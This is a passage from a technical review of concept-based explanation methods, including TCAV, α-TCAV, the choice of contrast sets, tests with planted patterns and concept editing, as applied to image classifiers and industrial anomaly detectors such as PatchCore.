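For a fixed number of contrast examples, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing one CAV from all the examples, using the difference of means, if an auditor needs the direction itself, for example to edit activations. If the auditor needs a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

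### Replacing the sign count with α-TCAV

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute the instability to the jump at zero, where an input with a derivative of 0.001 adds 1 to the count for the concept and an input with a derivative of −0.001 adds 0. They replace this jump with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so an input with a derivative near zero adds about 0.5. The parameter α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero gives every input a value of about 0.5.

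The same derivative can be precise for one part and noisy for another. For a group of inputs, they therefore divide each derivative Sᵢ by its standard error τᵢ, which is how much Sᵢ would vary if the auditor drew new examples:

score = average over inputs i of Φ(κ Sᵢ / τᵢ)

The standard error τᵢ is easy to estimate for a difference of means that the auditor has not rescaled to length 1. The auditor first takes the dot product of each example's activations with the gradient at input i. To get τᵢ², the auditor divides the variance of these products among the scratched parts by the number of scratched parts, does the same for the clean parts, and adds the two results.

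The constant κ sets the steepness. With κ = 1, each input contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive, assuming Gaussian errors and a flat prior on the derivative. A derivative of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5 then contributes Φ(0.4), or about 0.66, whereas ordinary TCAV would count it as 1.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that, with κ = 1/√(s−1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s smaller runs and no larger variance, although it needs only one CAV trained on all the examples. The new score removes the randomness that comes from splitting the examples into batches. For an exactly neutral input, its variance is about a third lower than the average's. The proof assumes that the CAVs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance. An auditor has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may hold only approximately.

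In the example with 80 scratched and 20 dented parts, the standard deviation of the score would be:

| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One ordinary TCAV score | 0.100 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.058 |
| Average of five smaller runs | 0.045 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.036 |

None of these values falls as the auditor adds photographs. The derivatives of the dented parts and their standard errors both shrink, but the ratio stays just as variable. Smoothing reduces the noise from neutral inputs but doesn't remove it.

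The two papers disagree about splitting the examples. Runs with fewer examples produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5 even when the effect is real. Take an input whose true derivative is three standard errors above zero when one CAV uses all the examples. Its expected contribution to the score is 0.999 with that single CAV, 0.91 when the auditor splits the examples among five runs, and 0.62 with 100 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau base their advice only on variance, which would be zero for a score that always came out at 0.5. Splitting is therefore safest when there are enough contrast examples for each run to get a good CAV.

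α-TCAV compares a derivative with its standard error, so it measures how certain the derivative's sign is. The auditor still needs the mean derivative to judge the size of the effect. A derivative of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 contributes almost a full vote, even if the concept barely affects the anomaly score.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of bird photographs, with ten visual attributes, ten bird classes and 250 redraws of the examples at each setting. Ordinary TCAV had the highest variance, and the version of α-TCAV matched to five runs had the lowest. But the ranking of the attributes hardly changed, so an auditor who only wants to know which concept matters most would probably get the same answer from ordinary TCAV.

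### How the contrast set shapes the direction

Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the average CAV under the difference-of-means method is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the contrast examples. The contrast set therefore influences the direction as much as the concept set does.

This explains why relative CAVs help with a detector. A probe trained to tell scratches from clean parts may learn only "unusual" in general, but one trained to tell scratches from other faults, such as dents, has to learn what sets a scratch apart.

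Take a layer with two activations, where the first responds to any irregularity and the second to the shape of the mark, positive for long thin marks and negative for round ones. On average, clean parts have activations (0, 0), scratched parts (4, 1) and dented parts (4, −1). Detector A ignores shape and computes the score a₁². Detector B uses both activations and computes a₁² + a₂². For an average scratched part, the derivatives are:

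| Contrast set | Difference of means | CAV | Derivative, detector A | Derivative, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean parts | (4, 1) | (0.97, 0.24) | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Dented parts | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

With clean parts as the contrast, both detectors appear to respond strongly to scratches, and the audit barely distinguishes them. With dented parts as the contrast, the audit shows that only detector B responds to the shape of a scratch. Detector A still flags the average scratched part, which scores 16 against a threshold of 10, so its zero in this comparison does not mean that it ignores scratches. It would flag an equally irregular dent just as readily. An auditor needs both contrast sets to learn both whether scratches raise the score and whether the detector treats them differently from other damage.

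A similar problem arises when researchers try to name what a single neuron responds to. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to golden retrievers. If the negative examples are all animals other than dogs, the label "pembroke" (another breed) fits the neuron about as well as "golden retriever". The paper proposes drawing the negatives from sibling concepts, in this case other dog breeds.

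The other faults should also be about as severe as the scratches. Suppose half of the contrast set consists of dented parts and the other half of faintly stained parts with activations (0, −1). Their joint mean is (2, −1), the difference from the scratched parts is (2, 2), and the CAV again points as much towards "irregular" as towards "long and thin". It is better to have a person match the faults by the visible size of the damage than to match them by anomaly score, which would spoil the test. If the score is roughly linear in the layer's activations, two sets with the same average score differ only in directions that leave the score unchanged, so the derivative comes out near zero for any concept.

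Contrasting scratches with other faults also takes more data than contrasting them with clean parts. In the example, the scratched parts are 4.1 units from the clean parts on average but only 2 units from the dented ones. With the same spread in each set, the auditor needs about four times as many examples to find the direction from dents to scratches with the same precision. The problem is worse in real layers. If a layer has 100 activations, each with variance 1, and each set has 10 examples, the random error in the difference of means has a typical length of 4.5, more than twice the real difference between scratches and dents. The derivative is less affected because only the error along the gradient changes it, which is about 0.45 for a gradient of length 1.

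A CAV also depends on the source of the photographs. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared CAVs trained for the same 32 concepts on two collections of labelled photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau cite it as evidence that two CAVs for one concept can point in quite different directions.

### Stable directions with the wrong name

These proofs concern how close an estimated CAV gets to the direction it would reach with unlimited examples, not whether that direction represents the concept it is named after. Suppose again that a hand-held camera took all the scratched photographs. If a scratch shifts the activations by (1, 0) and the camera shifts them by (0, 3), the difference of means converges to (1, 3), about 72 degrees away from "scratched". More photographs from the same two cameras make the auditor's estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

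Schnoor and colleagues saw a mild form of this confounding in their bird experiment. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV trained on all photographs together may partly represent species. For comparison, they built a reference direction by contrasting birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging over species. As the number of examples grew, the error of some smoothed scores relative to this reference rose slightly, because the CAV was converging on a direction that differs from the reference. They note that smoothing can account for estimation noise but cannot remove confounding. The reference direction is also estimated from labelled photographs, so the experiment has no independent record of what the network uses.

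A probe can also pass a stability check when its training labels are wrong. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of concept probes in language models, reports that about 72% of the example pairs for one concept originally had their positive and negative labels swapped. A difference of means computed from those pairs would point directly away from the concept, at 44% of its proper length, and its variance would still fall as 1/N. For some other concepts in the study, the negative examples expressed the opposite of the concept rather than its absence. A probe trained on such examples could show how the model separates the two opposites, but not whether it detects that the topic is present. A factory probe trained on deep scratches against shallow ones would have the same flaw, because every part in both sets has a scratch.

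## Tests of concept probes where the right answer is known

An auditor of a working detector has no known answer to check the audit's result against. Researchers can create one by planting a pattern in a network's training data and measuring how much the network relies on it. They then run the probe and compare its result with that measurement. These tests have almost always used image classifiers.

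### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to classify photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written at the bottom. Each network was trained at a different noise level p, the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0 every cab carried the word "cab", and at p = 0.3 each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to use the object, the caption, or both.

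To find out whether each network recognised the object or depended on the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. Accuracy should fall only if the network depends on the caption. They then built one CAV from photographs of the object and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

All four networks relied more on the object than on the caption when classifying cabs, and the object's TCAV score was high, as it should have been. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score both rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues call the match between accuracy and TCAV score close, but they show it in a chart without a measure of error, and four networks can establish only a rough trend.

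The cab networks also show that planting a pattern doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on it, since even captions that were always right did not become the main cue. Researchers therefore have to measure reliance, and accuracy on images without captions measures it only indirectly. A network might recognise a cab without a caption and still label it "cucumber" when that word appears on the image. Swapping the captions would have tested this.

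Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks and asked how much the object and the caption mattered. People identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment shows that heatmaps are hard to read, but it didn't test whether TCAV scores are easier, because participants did not see them.

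### Signals the auditor suspects and signals nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance more directly. Their classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays labelled "pre-puberty".

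After training, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. They treated a network as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

An auditor who suspects that the model relies on the tag can collect tagged X-rays as a concept set and test them against the "pre-puberty" output. With concept sets like this, TCAV revealed the model's reliance on the tag and on the stripes. It had trouble detecting reliance on the blur, even though the concept set showed exactly that blur.

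An auditor who has never thought of hospital tags would test only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the scores for these concepts differed between a network that relied on the tags and a normal one, since a difference might have raised suspicion. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the three signals. This does not prove that there is none, but a real auditor would be worse off because they would have no normal network to compare against.

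Adebayo and colleagues tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it didn't reliably solve this problem. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal unsuspected signals, and argues that some kinds may be effective.

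TCAV did better at avoiding false alarms. It did not indicate that normal networks relied on the planted signals, whereas heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the network ignored. A TCAV finding that a network relies on a pattern is therefore more trustworthy than a TCAV finding that nothing is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants in advance about possible planted signals. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

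| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Reliant network, not warned | Reliant network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the reliant network. The warning may also have made people more suspicious of normal networks, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 both with TCAV scores and with no explanation.

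### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of artificial images in which they control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They trained classifiers to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". An accurate network has to use both stripes and triangles to recognise that class, and colour is irrelevant. When colours and shapes varied independently, TCAV correctly gave only "stripes" and "triangle" high scores across several layers. The researchers then looked for conditions under which the scores mislead.

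**Disagreement between layers.** Let f be the function that turns activations a in an earlier layer into activations in a later one. Two CAVs from these layers, v₁ and v₂, are consistent if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this holds only if

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant, and g repeats itself exactly with every step of v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even a later-layer vector that they optimised for consistency left some error, though ordinary CAVs did better than random ones.

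The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. A cross should lower the output for the class "solid red squares" or leave it unchanged, but the concept "cross" seemed to raise it in one layer and lower it in the next, even though probes for shape were more than 93% accurate in every layer.

To find out how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement as |2(q − 0.5)|, where q is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than that of random CAVs. Agreement is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements, with 23% of individual results at 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, with 14% at 0.5 or lower. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. An auditor who checks several layers and finds an even split should probably report no conclusion.

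**Entanglement.** A CAV can also represent concepts other than the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of Elements and found that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated when colour and shape were independent, slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and nearly identical when "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

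When only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably did not use colour. This is weaker evidence than the switching test that Adebayo and colleagues used. Red guarantees a triangle in these data, so a network could raise its output for this class slightly in response to red without making a mistake. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in output would show whether the network uses colour.

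The recommended check is to compute the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and compare them with the expected values. For example, if the machine that scratches parts also leaves oil on them, the CAVs for "scratch" and "oil" may point in almost the same direction, and a high score for "oil" could be due to scratches.

Nicolson and colleagues check whether a CAV depends on position by mapping the length of its weight vector at each position in the image. An even map suggests that position does not matter, while a bright area shows which positions count most in detecting the concept.

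CAVs tied to one side of the image can be useful if the auditor makes them on purpose. They showed that the network had learned where the stripes needed to be for the class "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random.

Nicolson and colleagues also applied the three checks to a melanoma classifier, for which they didn't know the right answers. Probes for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate with random images as the contrast set, and 60 to 75% accurate with images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. Many of the TCAV scores still agreed across layers and matched what doctors would expect. But in the similarity check, with the "absent" images as the contrast set, the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were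 often more similar to each other than to any other CAV, perhaps because they shared a contrast set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful TCAV scores.

### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

An auditor can use low accuracy to detect a failed probe, but a probe can be highly accurate without having learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on an image classifier. For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images without a horse that it mistook for horse images. They used these images as the positive examples for another probe. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained without any examples of the concept were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

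Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. Some of the mistaken images may have shown similar animals, in which case the horse-free probe would also have learned something about what horses look like. Either way, a probe for "scratched" with 80% accuracy might get most of that accuracy from detecting oil that accompanies scratches.

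Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far the directions found by concept probes were from the true ones. They planted a timestamp in 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part. They found the true direction by comparing the activations for each image with and without the pattern. In every convolutional layer of one type of classifier, a support vector machine separated the examples better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction.

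Suppose, for example, that a scratch adds 1 to the first of two activations and nothing to the second, while a flickering lamp raises or lowers both by the same large random amount. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the lamp's effect and is the best way to recognise scratches, so a classifier will have a CAV close to (0.71, −0.71). The lamp's effect averages out in the difference of means, which leaves (1, 0), the true scratch direction.

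If a detector's anomaly score rises only with the second activation, a real scratch does not change the score. But the classifier's CAV gives a derivative of −0.71 for every input and a TCAV score of 0, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that scratches lower the anomaly score. An auditor should therefore not choose between the two methods on accuracy alone, unless the accuracy of one is close to chance.

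The difference of means still depends on well-matched examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking the concept and contrast sets from the same class, so that the CAV does not encode the features that distinguish the classes.

### Removing the training data behind a concept

An auditor who finds a concept in a network may want to know which training examples it was learned from. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, studied this by removing examples from the training set of an image classifier. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two concepts, "snake" and a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background.

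They used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image contributed to the probe's answers. They then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest estimates, retrained the networks from scratch, and fitted new probes with the same concept examples. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept. The largest removal was more than four times the number of snake photographs in the training set, which was only about 2,200.

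Konz and colleagues infer that a network learns a concept from many examples and that no small group of them is essential. They tested only two concepts, one type of network and one attribution method, TRAK. They had only 20 validation images for the detail concept, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points and a small effect would not have shown. TRAK also gave most of that concept's examples similar estimates, so the "top" images did not stand out much.

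If the result holds more widely, an auditor who finds a concept in a detector would learn little about where it came from. The auditor could not infer from a good scratch probe that scratched parts had slipped into the training data, and deleting a few suspicious photographs would probably not remove the concept. However, Konz and colleagues measured only whether the networks encode a concept, and the effect of training data on an anomaly score can be much easier to trace.

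In PatchCore, each vector in the memory bank comes from a particular photograph. If one of those photographs shows a scratch that nobody noticed, new scratches may closely match a vector in the bank and receive low anomaly scores. Deleting that photograph's vectors would raise the scores but would not change the network, so the activations, the CAV and the probe's accuracy would stay the same.

### Planting a pattern in a detector

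These experiments support using TCAV to confirm that a classifier relies on a visible pattern the auditor already suspects, provided the CAV passes checks on its direction. There appear to be no comparable tests of concept probes on anomaly detectors. Ruff and colleagues added known stripes to digits, but they examined their detectors with heatmaps.

Planting a pattern works differently in a detector that learns only from normal data, because there is no class to attach the pattern to. Such a detector should flag a pattern that is missing from its training data but not one that is common there. Researchers could train two detectors, one on clean parts without stickers and one on clean parts of which half carry a sticker. To measure reliance on the sticker, they could then paste stickers onto 200 new parts that neither detector flags. If the detector trained without stickers now flags 180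 of them (90%) and the other flags 4 (2%), a valid audit should find reliance only in the detector trained without stickers.

With PatchCore, both detectors would use the same network and differ only in their memory banks. A sticker probe would have the same accuracy in both, so only the anomaly score could reveal the difference. With an autoencoder, the probe might even be more accurate in the detector that ignores stickers, because that detector has to encode stickers to reconstruct them.

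The detector trained without stickers also poses a problem that did not arise in the classifier experiments. Adebayo and colleagues' reliant classifiers had seen the planted signal many times, and training rewarded them for representing it. A detector may never have seen the pattern that triggers it. It might represent every unfamiliar mark in much the same way, so a probe could find "unusual" but not "sticker". Tests on detectors would need to include both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, as well as some that the auditor does not know about.

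A simpler test compares a detector's built-in explanations with known labels. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector that classifies each anomaly as structural, such as damage, or logical, such as the wrong number of components. The classification was correct for 73.8% of anomalies on average. Agreement with labels is weaker evidence than a measured change in the detector's score, because a detector can name the right type while responding to something else in the image.

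Planted patterns also need to resemble real faults. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained detectors to predict named concepts using only artificial anomalies, then tested them on real ones. The training carried over in some product categories but not others. For metal nuts, the real anomalies matched the artificial ones poorly. Adding one real example of each defect type to the training data brought the two closer and raised the average concept AUROC to a modest 0.70. A probe that finds drawn scratches in a detector could likewise fail on scratches from the production line, so researchers should confirm a planted result on at least a few real faults.

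## Experiments that rebuild or edit a detector through its concepts

Planting a pattern requires training new detectors, so it is little help to an auditor whose detector is already running on a production line. That auditor can instead remove the concept from the detector's activations, without changing the trained weights, and measure how much the anomaly score changes.

### What an edit adds to a probe

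Editing a concept in a detector's activations measures the effect of the whole concept on the score. A probe's accuracy shows only that a layer encodes a concept such as scratches, and the derivative along the CAV measures only the effect of a very small change. For example, a one-class detector might have the score a₁² + a₂² and a threshold of 4, where the first activation encodes scratches. A part with activations (3, 1) scores 10. If the auditor sets the first activation to 0, its value at the centre, the score falls to 1 and the part passes, so the alarm depended on the scratch.

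Edits can mislead too. If the CAV points partly towards oil, removing "scratch" also removes oil. The edited activations may be a combination that no photograph produces, in which case the new score is weak evidence about real parts. A second fault in the same part can hide the effect of an edit. A part with activations (3, 3) scores 18. Without the scratch it still scores 9, which is above the threshold. An auditor who only counted alarms would conclude that the scratch made no difference, so it is better to record the scores.

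### Rebuilding the activations from concepts

Choi and colleagues replace a layer's activations with a version rebuilt from concepts alone. If the detector still separates normal from unusual inputs as well as it did before, the concepts contain enough information to account for its performance.

Let φ(x) be the activations of image x, with one vector for each position in the image. The matrix C has m columns, each a concept vector of length 1. Multiplying φ(x) by C gives m concept scores per position, and a small network g turns these scores back into activations:

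φ̂(x) = g(φ(x)C)

The later layers and the detector then run on φ̂(x) instead of φ(x), with their weights unchanged. Any information that the concept scores do not capture is lost.

Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance survives:

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt activations − 0.5) / (AUROC with original activations − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUROC that a random detector would achieve. If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.77, for example, completeness is 0.27/0.40, or about 0.68. The definition uses the best possible g, which training can only approximate, so a low value may reflect a poor g as well as poor concepts. Classification completeness is the same ratio computed from the classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 replaced by chance accuracy, which is 1 divided by the number of classes.

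The auditor does not choose these concepts. Training finds the vectors, and a person names each one afterwards by looking at the image patches that match it best. Choi and colleagues started from an existing method for classifiers, which trains C and g so that the rebuilt activations still give the right class and the concepts are coherent and distinct. They added three terms to its objective:

- The rebuilt activations should be close to the original ones.
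- The detector's score for each image should stay close to its original score, both for normal images and for a collection of outside images.
- The concept scores should separate the images that the detector flags from those it passes.

The last term, separability, is

J = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

where μ_out and μ_in are the average concept scores of flagged and passed images, and S measures the spread within the two groups. For a single concept, this is the squared gap between the averages divided by the spread. The groups come from the detector's own decisions, which can bias the choice of concepts.

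The experiments used a classifier of 50 animal species and five out-of-distribution detectors. MSP (maximum softmax probability) relies on the top class probability. ODIN does the same after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image, and Generalized ODIN is a variant that needs no outliers for tuning. Energy combines all the logits into −log Σ exp(logit). Mahalanobis measures how far the activations lie from the nearest class average. With photographs of places as the outliers, detection completeness was:

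| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier | With separability only | With the two closeness terms | With all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.814 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.899 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.859 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.880 | 0.950 | 0.961 |

The classifier's concepts kept 0.977 of the classifier's performance above chance but only 0.671 of the Energy detector's. The detector's figure fell to 0.557 when the outliers were images of textures. When the outliers were images of places, concepts learned with the closeness terms kept 0.943 to 0.965 of the detector's performance above chance, and they kept at least as much of the classifier's as before.

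The gap likely arises because a classifier needs less information than a detector. Suppose an image has logits (10, 2, 1) and the rebuilt activations give (5, 1, 0.5). The first class still has the largest logit, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. But the Energy score rises from about −10 to about −5, which makes the image look far more unusual. Choi and colleagues found that the older method distorted the distribution of detector scores in this way.

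The gap could therefore come from poor rebuilding rather than from the wrong concepts. The separability-only column helps distinguish these explanations, because that run did not require the rebuilt activations or scores to match the originals. Completeness still rose for all five detectors, by between 0.04 and 0.17, which suggests that the choice of concepts accounts for part of the gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the run also used outside images that were not used for the classifier's concepts.

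High completeness shows that a set of concepts is sufficient, but other sets may be too. If there are as many independent vectors as the layer has channels, even random ones would give a completeness of 1, because g could recover the activations exactly. Choi and colleagues used at most 100 concepts and compared them with the classifier's. An auditor should also measure completeness with the same number of random vectors, and count only the difference as evidence for the concepts.

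AUROC is also an average over many images, so two detectors can have the same AUROC and flag different images. The term that matches scores image by image reduces this problem. When separability was weighted heavily, the average match between a concept and its closest patches fell to 0.768. Choi and colleagues show people only patches that match above 0.8, so a person would have few examples from which to tell what the concept is.

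They rank the concepts by Shapley value, which averages how much completeness rises when a concept joins each possible subset of the others. Suppose "furry skin" alone gives a completeness of 0.5, "oval face" alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.9. Furry skin adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its value is 0.55. Oval face gets 0.35, and the two values add up to 0.9. An auditor could do the same calculation for their own concept by adding its CAV to C.

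For images that the classifier labelled "collie", the two most important concepts for the Energy detector looked like furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The detector accepted one out-of-distribution image as normal because the image scored as high for furry skin as a real collie, and it did contain fur. Choi and colleagues call such errors understandable. They report no study of whether users find the explanations helpful. Telling animals from landscapes is also a much coarser task than finding a scratch on a metal part.

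Choi and colleagues' method also needs outside images, which a factory may not have. Distorted copies of the normal photographs may be enough. When they used these copies for the Energy detector, completeness was 0.940, compared with 0.943 with outside images.

### Editing what PatchCore measures

PatchCore scores an image by how far its patches lie from their nearest stored neighbours. De Santis and colleagues therefore look for concepts in the residual r = z − m, the difference between a patch's vector z and its nearest normal neighbour m. They rewrite each residual with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input as a few active features from a learned dictionary:

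h = TopK(ReLU(Wᵀr)),  r̂ = Wh

The 64 columns of W are the features, each a unit vector. TopK keeps the four largest activations and sets the others to zero. The rebuilt residual r̂ approximates r, with error ε = r − r̂.

They train one sparse autoencoder per product category on a small calibration set, half of it normal and half anomalous. For each feature, the language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then receives the patches where the feature is most active, similar patches where it is inactive, and some normal photographs. It writes a description, such as "transistor lead tip not inserted into a board hole", and labels the feature as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. Labelling all 64 features of a category costs about $3.

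De Santis and colleagues edit each feature according to its label. They set distractor features to zero, multiply anomaly features by a factor α between 1 and 5, and leave uncertain features unchanged. They then add the leftover ε back, so the edit changes only what the features represent. PatchCore searches for the nearest neighbour again and computes the score as usual.

The effect of a single feature on a patch's distance follows from the design. An active feature with direction w has the activation h = w·r, so removing it gives

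‖r − hw‖² = ‖r‖² − h²

For r = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the activation is 3, and removing the feature reduces the distance from 5 to 4. Doubling the feature instead gives (6, 4) and a distance of about 7.2, unless the new search finds a closer neighbour.

Removing an active feature therefore always reduces the patch's distance, whatever the feature represents. So does removing the component of r along a CAV or any other direction. A lower score after such an edit doesn't by itself show that the detector uses the concept. An auditor also has to compare the fall in score with the fall for random directions, and check whether it is larger for faulty parts than for clean ones. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, removing the component along a random direction reduces the squared distance by a thousandth on average.

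De Santis and colleagues compared the language model's labels with two alternatives. One edited randomly chosen features, in the same numbers. The other used only the calibration scores, treating a feature as an anomaly if it separated the calibration images with an AUROC above 0.5 and as a distractor if it was below 0.5. They tested 40 categories from four benchmarks, and three more from RobustAD, which has real changes in lighting, position and background. The average AUROC for the combined edit was:

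| Features edited | 40 categories | RobustAD, original conditions | RobustAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8724 | 0.8745 | 0.6069 |
| Random | 0.8545 | 0.8906 | 0.6062 |
| Chosen by calibration scores | 0.8811 | 0.8910 | 0.5638 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.8857 | 0.9056 | 0.6599 |

On the 40 categories, random edits made the detector slightly worse, while edits based on the language model's labels made it slightly better, so it matters which features are edited. But edits based on calibration scores did nearly as well without using any descriptions. The gap was even smaller under artificial blur, noise and changes of brightness and contrast, with 0.8190 for the calibration scores and 0.8210 for the language model.

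They differed much more under the real changes in RobustAD, where edits based on calibration scores lowered the AUROC to 0.5638. A feature can separate a few calibration images by accident, for example because the faulty parts stood under a brighter lamp, and then fail when the lamp changes. A description such as "glare" could reveal that the feature responds to lighting. De Santis and colleagues conclude that a feature's meaning adds information beyond its calibration score.

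The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only three categories. Most of the gain from 0.6069 to 0.6599 comes from circuit boards, where AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.52. That is still only about chance, and would be useless in a factory. The other two categories gained less than 0.02 each. Under the original conditions, random edits raised the RobustAD average by 0.016, so part of the improvement there does not come from the labels.

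The single-feature tests give more direct evidence of whether the detector uses a feature. De Santis and colleagues switched off or doubled each active feature in every test image and measured the change in the anomaly score. Switching off a feature labelled as an anomaly lowered scores more for anomalous images than for normal ones, and doubling it raised scores more for anomalous images. Both differences were significant across the 43 categories (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ after correction for multiple tests). Changing features labelled as distractors affected the scores of anomalous and normal images about equally.

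The differences between the labels came mainly from the features with the largest effects. In one hand-picked image of piled bags, switching off a feature described as an upside-down packet label cut the score by 42%. Distractors showed no significant difference, although doubling them raised the score more on normal images, and this difference came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08). These results support the labels only as a group.

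The AUROC gains are an even weaker test of the labels. On ten categories, De Santis and colleagues repeated the labelling with two open models, Gemma and Qwen. The three sets of labels differed from one another on 19% to 32% of the features, yet all three raised the detector's AUROC, from 0.865 to between 0.879 and 0.890. If changing up to a third of the labels makes so little difference, a higher AUROC is weak evidence that a given feature was labelled correctly.

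PatchCore also doesn't depend much on the 64 features. When De Santis and colleagues scored the images with the rebuilt residuals alone, the AUROC averaged 0.8368 over the 40 categories. With only the leftover ε, without the features, it averaged 0.8697, almost the same as the original 0.8724. Detection completeness calculated from these averages is 0.90 for the features and 0.99 for the leftover.

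The features are therefore nearly sufficient but not necessary. The information that separates faulty from normal parts appears many times in the residual, so an audit that removes one copy may find hardly any effect. An auditor who deletes a scratch direction and sees the AUROC hold steady cannot conclude that the detector ignores scratches, because the residual may still contain information about them.

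When De Santis and colleagues left out ε and edited only the rebuilt residuals, the choice of features mattered more. Choosing features by the language model's labels raised the AUROC from 0.8368 to 0.8551, while one random choice lowered it to 0.7899. This is a cleaner test of the labels, but on a weaker detector than the one in use.

The method does not help every detector. On five categories, the combined edit raised PatchCore's AUROC by 2.9 percentage points with DINOv3, the network used in the main experiments, and by 1.8 points with SwinV2. With WideResNet, a common choice for PatchCore, it lowered the AUROC by 0.2 points. For FRE, a detector that scores the error in rebuilding a network's activations, it added 2.0 points on the original images and nothing on corrupted ones.

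De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can harm a detector and that the method needs anomalous examples, both to learn the features and to choose α. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, because the language model may misread the examples and one feature may respond to several unrelated patterns.

### Changing the image until it passes

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) change the image rather than the detector's weights or activations. They train a generator network to turn an anomalous image into a similar one with a low anomaly score. If the detector flags a green seven but not an otherwise similar red one, it flagged the green seven because of its colour.

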